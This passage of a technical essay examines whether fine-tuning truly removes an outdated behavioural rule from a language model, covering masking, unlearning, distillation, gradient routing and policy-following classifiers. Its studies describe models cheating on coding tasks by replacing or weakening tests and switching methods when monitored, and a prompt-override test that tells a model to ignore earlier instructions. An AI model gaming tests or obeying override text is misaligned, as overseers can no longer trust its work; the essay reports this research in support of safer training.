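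The same mechanism could make it hard to install a new rule. If the invented refund assistant initially gives the answer "14 days" once in 10,000 answers, a run that samples 3,000 answers, as each of these did, has about a 74% chance of never producing it. Reinforcement learning would then have no correct answer to reward, so a developer would first need supervised examples or a prompt that states the new period.

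### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

*Retaining by Doing* measured how much less reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other abilities than supervised training on another model's answers does. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement:

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
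|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The other tasks included two safety tests, which are closer to behavioural rules than arithmetic is. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning barely reduced instruction-following in a family of reasoning models.

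*Retaining by Doing* attributes the lower forgetting in reinforcement learning to on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes as it trains. Removing a penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused similarly little forgetting. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers collected once from the original model weren't enough to achieve this.

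Shenfeld and colleagues give a more specific explanation. They measure how far training has moved the model on the new task with

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and KL is a measure of how much their probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. In a small image network, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in language models 71%. Many different models can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original. When the researchers gave the small network supervised labels chosen to keep the distance as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

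This advantage may be smaller when a new rule contradicts an old one. Suppose the refund assistant says "30 days" 99% of the time and "14 days" 1% of the time, and training swaps the two. The distance is then at least 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, whichever method the developer uses. Reinforcement learning can still avoid needless changes to wording and tone. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified model that fitting the style of the training examples can cause forgetting during supervised training, even when every example is correct. But its analysis assumes that the old and new tasks share the same underlying rule, which isn't true when the policy changes.

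The distance may not be the whole explanation. *Retaining by Doing* found that it didn't always predict forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original than a supervised one, yet kept more of its abilities. But they measured the distance on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

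Rojas Nunez and colleagues also searched the models, which had 3 billion parameters and had learned to answer science questions, for the attention heads involved in answering chemistry questions. They found 297 such heads in the original model. About 52% of these were also involved in the supervised model, and about 68% in the reinforcement model.

These sets were so large that they would overlap considerably by chance. The 297 heads were 51.6% of the model's heads, so a random set as large as the supervised model's would include about 46% of them, and one as large as the reinforcement model's about 51%. The supervised model was only 6 percentage points above chance, and the reinforcement model 17. That still favours reinforcement learning, but repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much the sets vary without further training. The reinforcement stage started from the supervised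 model, so if the difference is real, the later training brought back parts of the original mechanism that the first stage had displaced.

None of these comparisons tested whether a replaced rule returns, so they don't settle whether reinforcement learning also leaves more of an old rule in place.

### Whether narrow fine-tuning is a good stand-in

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) object in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that models fine-tuned on one narrow topic may be poor stand-ins for broadly trained models. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice.

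For each model, they ran unrelated web text through the original and fine-tuned versions and averaged the difference in internal activity:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

at each of the first five tokens. This difference alone revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added it back more strongly while the model wrote, the model produced text similar to its training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified at least the broad aim of the training in 91% of the models. An agent that could only put questions to the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Broad chat training left few or no such traces.

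Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its error by always favouring cake-related text. Removing the trace made the models worse on the fine-tuning data, but in two of three cases it made them better on unrelated text.

The objection applies to much of the evidence for masking and gating. If narrow training instils a behaviour unusually strongly, experiments that first train a model to write insecure code or give bad advice may exaggerate how well an old rule survives fine-tuning. Broad training might produce a weaker rule that is easier to remove, or one spread so widely through the model that it is harder to remove.

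A change of policy is often narrow itself. A shop that fine-tunes its assistant on refund chats is doing something much closer to these experiments than to the training of a commercial chat model. But the old rule may have come from broad training, and such a rule may behave differently from one learned in narrow training. Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude, and the cheating model trained on 80 environments, provide some evidence about that case. In both, good behaviour depended heavily on context even though the training wasn't limited to a single narrow topic.

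Researchers can also make their experiments less artificial by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. When Minder and colleagues did this, even one web text for every ten training examples reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably work out more than the general topic. But the added text sometimes made the models learn the intended facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers using this method to test for masking would therefore have to check that the model had learned the old rule properly before training the new one over it.

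## Whether training can remove the old rule

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model to give new answers, and any loss of the old rule was a side effect. Other methods are meant to remove the part of the model that produces the rule, or to keep that part separate from the start so that the developer can delete it later.

### Moving the weights away from the old solution

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric account of why ordinary fine-tuning can leave an old rule in place. They treat each possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a landscape, where height is the network's error. Two low points are "mode connected" if some path between them stays low. The simplest path is a straight line:

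θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and t runs from 0 to 1. The line crosses a barrier if the error along it rises well above the error at its two ends. Two networks can differ only in the order of their neurons, so the researchers looked for barriers that remained after matching up the neurons.

Two models can be called mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. One model might recognise a plane by its shape and another by the sky behind it. Both would label ordinary photographs correctly, but only the second would fail if the background changed.

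To create such differences, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to some training images, in a position that gave away the correct label. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,500 clean images without boxes. These are the accuracies for a set with ten classes, when 60% of the original images had a box:

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in random place | Correct box, different image |
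|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

A model that ignored the box would score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, where only the box indicates the answer scored as correct. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models did well on clean images but still followed the box when it appeared. The clean images never contradicted the box, so training did not push the models to stop using it. The experiment is more like leaving an old policy out of the new data than replacing it.

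At small and medium learning rates, there was generally no loss barrier along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned models' weights. At a large rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned models stopped relying on the box. But large rates can also distort useful features so much that fine-tuning needs nearly as much data as training from scratch.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates a barrier deliberately. It minimises

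E_clean + |1 − E_line| + D

E_clean is the error on clean images. E_line is the error on images with boxes, measured at random points on the line between the new weights and the old ones. The second term pushes E_line towards 1, which moves the model to a different solution. D measures how much the model's average internal activity for each class differs between images with and without a box, and the third term favours a solution that ignores the box.

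The developer has to know what the cue is and have labelled examples that contain it. The other methods in the table used only clean images, so this extra information may explain part of the method's advantage. The method also worked less well on a set with 100 classes, where guessing would score 1%. The model still followed the box on 14.6% of the images in the last test when 60% of the original images had boxes, and on 46.0% when 90% had them.

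The theoretical evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence. Lubana and colleagues claim that if networks are large enough, a path of low loss always connects two models that use different mechanisms. One critic objected that earlier proofs assumed a single best solution, apart from reordering neurons, so there would be no different mechanisms to connect. The critic later accepted that a 2019 proof by Nguyen supports the claim, but only if one layer has two neurons for every training example, or 100,000 neurons for 50,000 images.

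Lubana and colleagues' main conjecture is that a barrier on the straight line implies different mechanisms. Their conclusion that fine-tuning has kept the old mechanism also relies on the converse, that no barrier implies the same mechanism. They acknowledge exceptions to the converse.

Neither problem affects the accuracies in the table, which measure reliance on the box directly. The researchers also found curved low-loss paths between real networks that used different mechanisms, so the evidence for these paths doesn't depend on the proof. A barrier on the straight line therefore needn't trap a model, because training can go around it. The experiments still provide good evidence that image classifiers can keep an old cue after fine-tuning on data without it. They don't test whether connectivity-based fine-tuning would remove a language model's behavioural rule.

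### Training the new rule in more contexts

A simpler method is to teach the new rule in many formats, languages and kinds of task. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and the main work is writing the extra examples. Mai and Kaczér added situations to benign examples, and Kutasov and colleagues added tools and varied system prompts to safety training. Both changes reduced bad behaviour outside the original training context.

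The size of the second effect is less certain than its direction. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) quotes Anthropic describing a "small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better on the tests.

In the formula for the invented refund assistant, varied training raises m, the resemblance to the new training. If examples of returns pages raise m for that task from 0.2 to 0.8, the masked assistant's rate of old answers there falls from 69% to about 6%. But the strength of the old rule, a, is still 2, so any context that remains at m = 0.2 still produces the old answer 69% of the time. Varied training may also weaken the rule itself, but fewer old answers in the new contexts wouldn't prove that it had.

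Anthropic has proposed model spec midtraining, which is meant to broaden what a model learns from fine-tuning examples. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on varied synthetic documents that explain the intended principles and the reasons for them. The hypothesis is that examples alone don't settle how far a rule extends. For instance, chats about 14-day returns fit both "the period is now 14 days" and "say 14 days in chats". Documents explaining the change could make the model more likely to learn the first rule, but they would still add a new rule rather than remove the old one.

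### Distilling the new behaviour into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to separate what a model does from what its weights still contain.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a control model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's outputs on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers retrained it on Korean for up to 500 steps, it learned the language much faster than the control did. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to match the control's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control.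 Since the bilingual model and the new network had been trained to match the same outputs, the difference between them must have come from their starting weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

This is strong evidence that matching a control's answers doesn't guarantee erasure. It also suggests a remedy, but a developer who already had such a control could use it directly. Lee and colleagues made a teacher that took less compute to produce by applying an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then distilled it into a new network. The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

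The results depended on the teacher model. In the arithmetic experiment, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity, left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly before distillation. In their method, UNDO, the student starts with the weights

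θ_student = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its old value before the noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest, UNDO was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

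The damage to other abilities was clearer in an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues shrank its weights by a quarter, added no noise, and removed knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. Relearning became slower, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%. Some competing methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training.

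Distillation can discard an old behavioural rule that the teacher never shows, but the choice of prompts matters as much as the student's fresh weights. If the masked refund assistant is the teacher and the prompts include returns pages, the assistant will give the old answer on many of them and the student will learn to copy it. If the prompts leave out returns pages, the student never sees how the teacher responds to them and has to generalise from the other prompts.

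Two papers from 2026 distil into existing models, which avoids the cost of a fresh one but loses the protection of fresh weights. *DUET* (2026) starts with a prompt that makes a model withhold information about Harry Potter, then trains the model to behave that way without the prompt. The researchers tested it by adding an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Higher scores mean that more of the information came back:

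| Model | Ordinary questions | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Original model with the withholding prompt | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 7.27 |

Training therefore made the new behaviour much harder to undo with a prompt. But the experiment with Korean shows why we can't tell from this result whether the information is still in the weights.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distils a model that never learned hazardous biology into an existing model, Zephyr-7B-beta. It then fine-tunes Zephyr on school mathematics problems, for four passes through the data, to test whether the forgetting lasts. This can show whether unrelated training brings the knowledge back, but retraining on biology would be a harder test.

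### Keeping unwanted material out of pre-training

A developer can also prevent the model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8–9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to recover harmless documents that the list had caught. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

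They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related text. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard. The filtered models could use hazardous information in the prompt, because they could still read and reason about biology.

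O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and some of this training even raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect it taught the models to exploit weaknesses in the test. Training on false information is evidently not a reliable substitute for filtering out the true information.

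They doubt that filtering works as well for behaviour as it does for scientific facts. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, but a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Models may also need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. In their tests of other researchers' models, filtering out toxic and harmful text didn't consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning.

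*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a more favourable result for misaligned behaviour. Removing discussions of AI from the pre-training data reduced this behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. The paper concludes that adding good examples may be more useful than removing every bad one.

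Neither approach suits the invented refund assistant. So many shops have a 30-day return period that filtering out mentions of it from web text would be hopeless, and the assistant learned this shop's rule in fine-tuning.

### Confining a behaviour to separate weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method for controlling which weights each training example can change. If examples of an unwanted behaviour can change only a reserved set of weights, the developer can later delete those weights.

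In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology knowledge. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, and in each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the weights of these heads and units. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

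They then retrained the model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained normally on everything. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. A model with RMU applied after training took only 50. Their method needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Routing can also work on unlabelled examples. The researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once the reserved weights had begun to handle Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changed those weights.

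Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to behaviour. They added two sets of neurons to Qwen3-8B, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flagged some of the model's cheating. If g is the update that a group of examples calls for, the two sets changed according to

kept neurons: g(unflagged) + g(anchor)
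deleted neurons: g(unflagged) + 2g(flagged)

The anchor examples came from separate coding tasks that offered no way to cheat, and the model attempted them with only the kept neurons active.

The main task was Countdown-Code, a number puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing a check from the test, or changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first method. When training penalised that method, the model stopped using it and switched to removing the check, which it did in about 26% of attempts.

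With routing, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the second set of neurons, all kinds of cheating fell to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. In a comparison without routing, both sets learned from every example, and deleting one left cheating at about 22%.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating examples had labels. When told to cheat in the prompt, the resulting model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for both the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data. Zero in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run.

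The model cheated less than a control that had never seen the cheating examples, so this isn't erasure in the strict sense. Cheating less may be welcome in a safety test, but Ward and colleagues note that it can also mean failing to follow the user's instructions.

Even with routing, the neurons a developer keeps may learn forms of cheating that the monitor misses, and the neurons marked for deletion may learn skills that the model needs. In some small experiments, the complete model cheated so much that it stopped practising the real task. Routing must also be in place while the model learns the behaviour, so the shop would have had to put the 30-day rule in separate weights before it knew that the period would change.

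The approach is still developing. Anthropic has also described *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a study of isolating potentially dangerous knowledge in modules that developers can switch on or off.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

If the shop has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before it taught the 30-day rule, it can restart training from there and leave out the old refund examples. This replaces the current assistant with one very close to the never-taught control, rather than removing the rule from the current assistant.

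No published study seems to compare this approach with the others for a behavioural rule. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained two students to produce the same outputs from different starting weights. The student whose starting weights had never held the unwanted ability, Korean, relearned it much more slowly. But that student started from random weights, whereas an earlier checkpoint would already have most of the abilities the shop needs.

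How much work it takes to go back depends on how much training followed the checkpoint. If the refund examples were the last thing the shop trained on, going back takes little work. If they were the first of ten rounds of training, the shop has to repeat the other nine and test the assistant again. It also has to search the data from those nine rounds for the old rule, since examples of good tone, for instance, might include chats in which the earlier assistant quoted 30 days. A shop that bought an already fine-tuned assistant may have no suitable checkpoint at all.

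Even a clean restart of fine-tuning keeps what the model learned in pre-training, so the assistant may still write "30 days" by default, or because the shop's old returns page was in the web data.

### Removing a rule without damaging other abilities

A model can often work without a hazardous fact, but a rule of conduct usually depends on abilities that the model needs for other tasks. To apply either the old 30-day rule or the new 14-day rule, the refund assistant has to recognise a request, read the order date, count the days and write an answer. The only part specific to the old rule may be the link between a refund question and "30 days", and that phrase has other uses, such as stating when an invoice is due.

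A method that damages the weights broadly may break this link along with much else, while a precise method has to find the link first. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that the total change in a model's weights is a poor guide to how well unlearning will last. A large change may fall on weights that the remaining abilities need, and a smaller change can last better if it falls mainly on weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge. But a model may have few weights that serve only one behavioural rule.

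A badly damaged model may relearn an old rule slowly because it learns everything slowly, so resistance to retraining has to be judged together with the model's other abilities. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by comparing their model with less-trained filtered models that had the same general performance. Late in retraining, their model's relearning curve came to match that of an equivalent model with weaker filtering.

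A successful test also covers only the retraining and contexts the researchers tried. Lee and colleagues retrained their small models for up to 500 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues went to 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues note that even 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They also found that combining two tests exposed failures that separate tests had missed. Some of their models resisted fine-tuning, and others resisted using hazardous information in the prompt, but none resisted the two combined.

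A comparison with a control model that was never taught the old rule also covers only the contexts tested. Sampling more answers to the same refund questions gives a more precise rate for those questions, but no information about a returns page in an untested format.

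## Relying on fine-tuning to carry out a change of policy

A revised policy document has no effect on a model until something applies it. A developer can write new training examples, change the graders (the scoring rules in reinforcement learning), put the new policy in the system prompt, or have a separate classifier check the model's inputs and outputs. Each method leaves the old rule a different way to persist:

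| Method | What changes | How the old rule can persist |
|---|---|---|
| New examples or graders | The model's weights | Training may mask it |
| New system prompt | The text the model reads | It stays in the weights and may still govern the answer |
| Classifier retrained on new labels | The classifier's weights | Training may mask it in the classifier too |
| Classifier that reads the policy | The text the classifier reads | The classifier may judge by habit instead of by the text |

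OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company teaches its safety policies directly to its main reasoning models during training and uses classifiers as further checks. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, so a change of policy means retraining it. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a policy as input, together with the content they have to judge.

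OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and can update the tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them later. Supplying a rule as text makes sense when the developer expects to change it, because the developer then has no training to undo.

### A habit that outlasted its source

There seems to be no public case where a developer replaced a policy by fine-tuning and the old policy later returned in use. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since finding such a case would require testing for rules the developer no longer enforces.

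The closest documented case is an unintended habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for that personality tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

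Answers from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common in them as in other answers. But as mentions increased during training under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and its supervised data already contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command for users who wanted to remove that instruction.

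The GPT-5.5 case shows that a behaviour can persist after a product decision to end it. It isn't a clean case of masking by fine-tuning, because nobody had trained the model to drop the habit. One likely cause of the persistence is training data written by earlier models. In the invented refund assistant example, the shop could accidentally teach the 30-day rule again by training a new version on old chat logs.

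### Training a rule in or supplying it as text

A written policy is quicker to change than one trained in by fine-tuning, but models don't always apply it accurately. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The two models scored 46.3% and 43.6%. The general models they were built from scored about 32%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

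OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the gpt-oss-safeguard models. It also warns that these models' written reasoning may not reflect the policy they were given, so a developer can't confirm that a model applied the new policy just by reading its reasoning.

In *BABELSAFE* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured the effects of training and text separately. They drew safety rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings and trained a classifier, BabelGuard-7B, to apply them. To imitate a policy update, they left 10% of the rules out of the first stage of training and taught them in a second stage, along with about five examples for each earlier rule.

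The classifier's F1 score combines the share of violations it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. After the update, F1 on simple queries was 0.97 for both first-stage and second-stage rules. On model responses, which were harder to judge, it was 0.66 for first-stage rules and 0.67 for second-stage rules.

The update worked well, but it doesn't test whether a new rule can replace an old one, because the second-stage rules added to the first-stage rules without contradicting them. The classifier was also trained on the earlier rules again and was given the relevant rule during the test.

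Other results from Zhao and colleagues are more useful for choosing between training and text:

| Rules tested | Simple queries | Disguised queries | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained, no text | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Not yet trained, text supplied | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Trained, no text | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Trained, text supplied | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The upper two rows cover only the rules left out at first, while the lower two cover all of them, so comparisons between the pairs are approximate. On queries, training appears to help much more than supplying the text does. Once the classifier had learned the rules, the text added only 0.02 on queries but 0.12 on responses. BabelSafe's training data contained queries and no responses, so the text helped most with the kind of input the training hadn't covered. Responses also left more room for improvement, which may explain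 part of the difference.

This suggests training the refund assistant on answers that give the 14-day refund period, for accuracy in familiar chats, and also stating the period in the prompt for tasks the training examples didn't cover.

### When the text contradicts a trained-in rule

The prompt is less useful if the model keeps applying an old rule instead. In *Alignment Inertia* (2026), Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei tried to measure how often this happens. They first asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without a policy, whether to remove or allow medical claims and social media posts. They then supplied a more permissive or a more restrictive policy and counted how many of the original decisions changed. They also fine-tuned the models on examples labelled under each policy.

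These are the percentages of decisions that changed. The permissive policy was tested on content the model had removed, and the restrictive one on content it had allowed. An asterisk marks training sets of just over 500 examples instead of the planned 1,500:

| Model and content | Permissive: prompt | Permissive: fine-tuning | Restrictive: prompt | Restrictive: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
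| Llama, medical | 69.4 | 33.1* | 10.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama, hate speech | 50.9 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 21.3 |
| Mistral, medical | 80.0 | 59.0* | 67.4 | 49.5* |
| Mistral, hate speech | 73.4 | 64.0 | 58.1 | 11.6 |

Barreto and colleagues interpret the unchanged decisions as resistance from earlier training. If they are right, prompts often failed to overcome it, and fine-tuning did worse than prompting in six of eight comparisons. Three of those six used the smaller training sets.

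The measure has a more serious problem. For each model and topic, the content tested under the two policies adds up to the whole test set, so the measure seems to include many cases where the new policy agrees with the original decision and keeping that decision was correct.

In the restrictive hate-speech test, Llama had originally allowed 127 posts. The reported percentages imply that 99 of these were neither hateful nor offensive, so a ban on offensive content should have left them up. The fine-tuned model removed 5 of those 99 and 22 of the other 28. Its score of 21.3% understates how far it adopted the new policy, because the score counts removals across all 127 posts, and the model changed 79% of the decisions that needed changing. The prompt changed 61 decisions, so it must have removed at least 33 inoffensive posts.

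In this case, fine-tuning probably carried out the new policy better than the prompt did. We can't read the figures for the other conditions as rates of resistance either, unless we know which decisions should have changed. A developer running a similar test should label the correct answer under both the old and new policies and score only the cases where they differ.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a cleaner test that resembles withdrawing a rule. They took content that broke one or more rules in a list, deleted only those rules, and checked whether the model now called the content safe. Qwen3-4B called it safe 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to apply supplied policies, called it safe 36% of the time.

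Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the models' prior views about the content. But when they removed the entire list, the models mostly called everything safe, so the other rules must also have contributed, perhaps because the models stretched a remaining rule to fit. For a developer, this means that deleting a sentence from the policy may not withdraw the rule.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with images, in which a model judges the same picture under different policies and gets credit only if its decision changes correctly. The scores out of 100 were 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, 45.5 for GPT-5.4, 18.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.6 for Llama Guard 4. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

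Training can improve a model's ability to apply the policy in its prompt. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of prompts that had the same image but different policies, one allowing the image and the other prohibiting it. The model scored 72.1, while a model of the same family and size without this training scored 4.8. It did almost as well on policies it hadn't seen in training. *SingGuard* (2026) uses the same idea, editing the rules and then relabelling each example.

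The shop could apply this by training its assistant on prompts that state many different refund periods, with answers that always match the prompt. This would train the assistant to read the policy in the prompt rather than to say "14 days", and the next change might need only an edit to the prompt. The assistant could still fall back on 30 days when the prompt left out the period.

Even when an old rule doesn't influence a model, the model can misapply a complicated new one. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models policies with about 20 rules each and asked which rules a conversation broke. GPT-5.5 found the exact set 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9% when the policies used unfamiliar concepts made up for the test. A refund policy with an exception for orders placed before the change is of the second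 kind.

The position of the policy also matters. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicting instructions in tasks that involved tools or writing files. In all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model followed a policy less often when it was placed first in the system prompt than when the same words were in a user's message. Moving the policy after the competing instruction helped some models, but their preference for later text could also help an attacker who inserts instructions. A developer should therefore test the prompt in the position where the product will use it.

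### What a clean test result covers

Suppose the retrained refund assistant gives no old answers in 1,000 standard tests. If its true rate on such questions is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%, as long as the tests are a fair sample of standard questions and the answers are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions would support a much weaker conclusion.

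Now suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day, 2% of them in contexts that the tests don't cover, and that it gives the old answer to 20% of those. The number of old answers a day is

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4,000

The 1,000 clean tests are compatible with this, and running 10,000 would only lower the bound on standard questions to 0.03%.

Sampling real requests would work better here. The 4,000 old answers make up 0.4% of all answers, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. But the shop can take this sample only after launch, and it would probably miss rarer problems. If the untested contexts made up 0.02% of requests, there would be 40 old answers a day, and the same sample would have only about a 4% chance of including one.

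If the shop knows which context to try, 14 prompts give it a 95% chance of seeing an old answer that appears there 20% of the time. This takes far less effort than searching for the old answer by adding tests where the assistant already does well.

### A test plan for superseded rules

When a policy changes, developers should record the old answer, the new answer and the date of the change in their tests, rather than deleting the old tests or only replacing the expected answers. A test that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish a return to the old answer of "30 days" from an ordinary mistake such as "15 days".

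The shop should then run these tests in contexts that differ from the new training examples:

| What to vary | Examples for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Format | Chat, email, web page, table |
| Language | English, French, Turkish |
| Kind of task | Answering, drafting, summarising, issuing a refund |
| Resemblance to the old training data | With and without the old order form's layout |

Testing every combination takes 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 groups of prompts. If a group of 59 answers contains no old answers, the shop can rule out a rate of old answers above 5% in that context with 95% confidence. Testing all 96 groups this way takes 5,664 answers. If that is too many, the shop can start with the combinations that customers use most and those where a mistake would do the most harm.

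Each group should include different questions and several answers to each. The shop should also run part of the plan without the policy text in the prompt. If old answers appear only without that text, the prompt is suppressing the old rule, and the shop needs to include the text in every product that uses the assistant.

The shop has to keep the old training data, or at least a description of it, to find prompts that resemble it. If the shop has access to the model's weights, it can also look for prompts that produce similar internal activity. Similar activity predicted the old rule's revival better than similar wording did. If customers who ordered before the change still have 30 days, the tests should cover their orders too.

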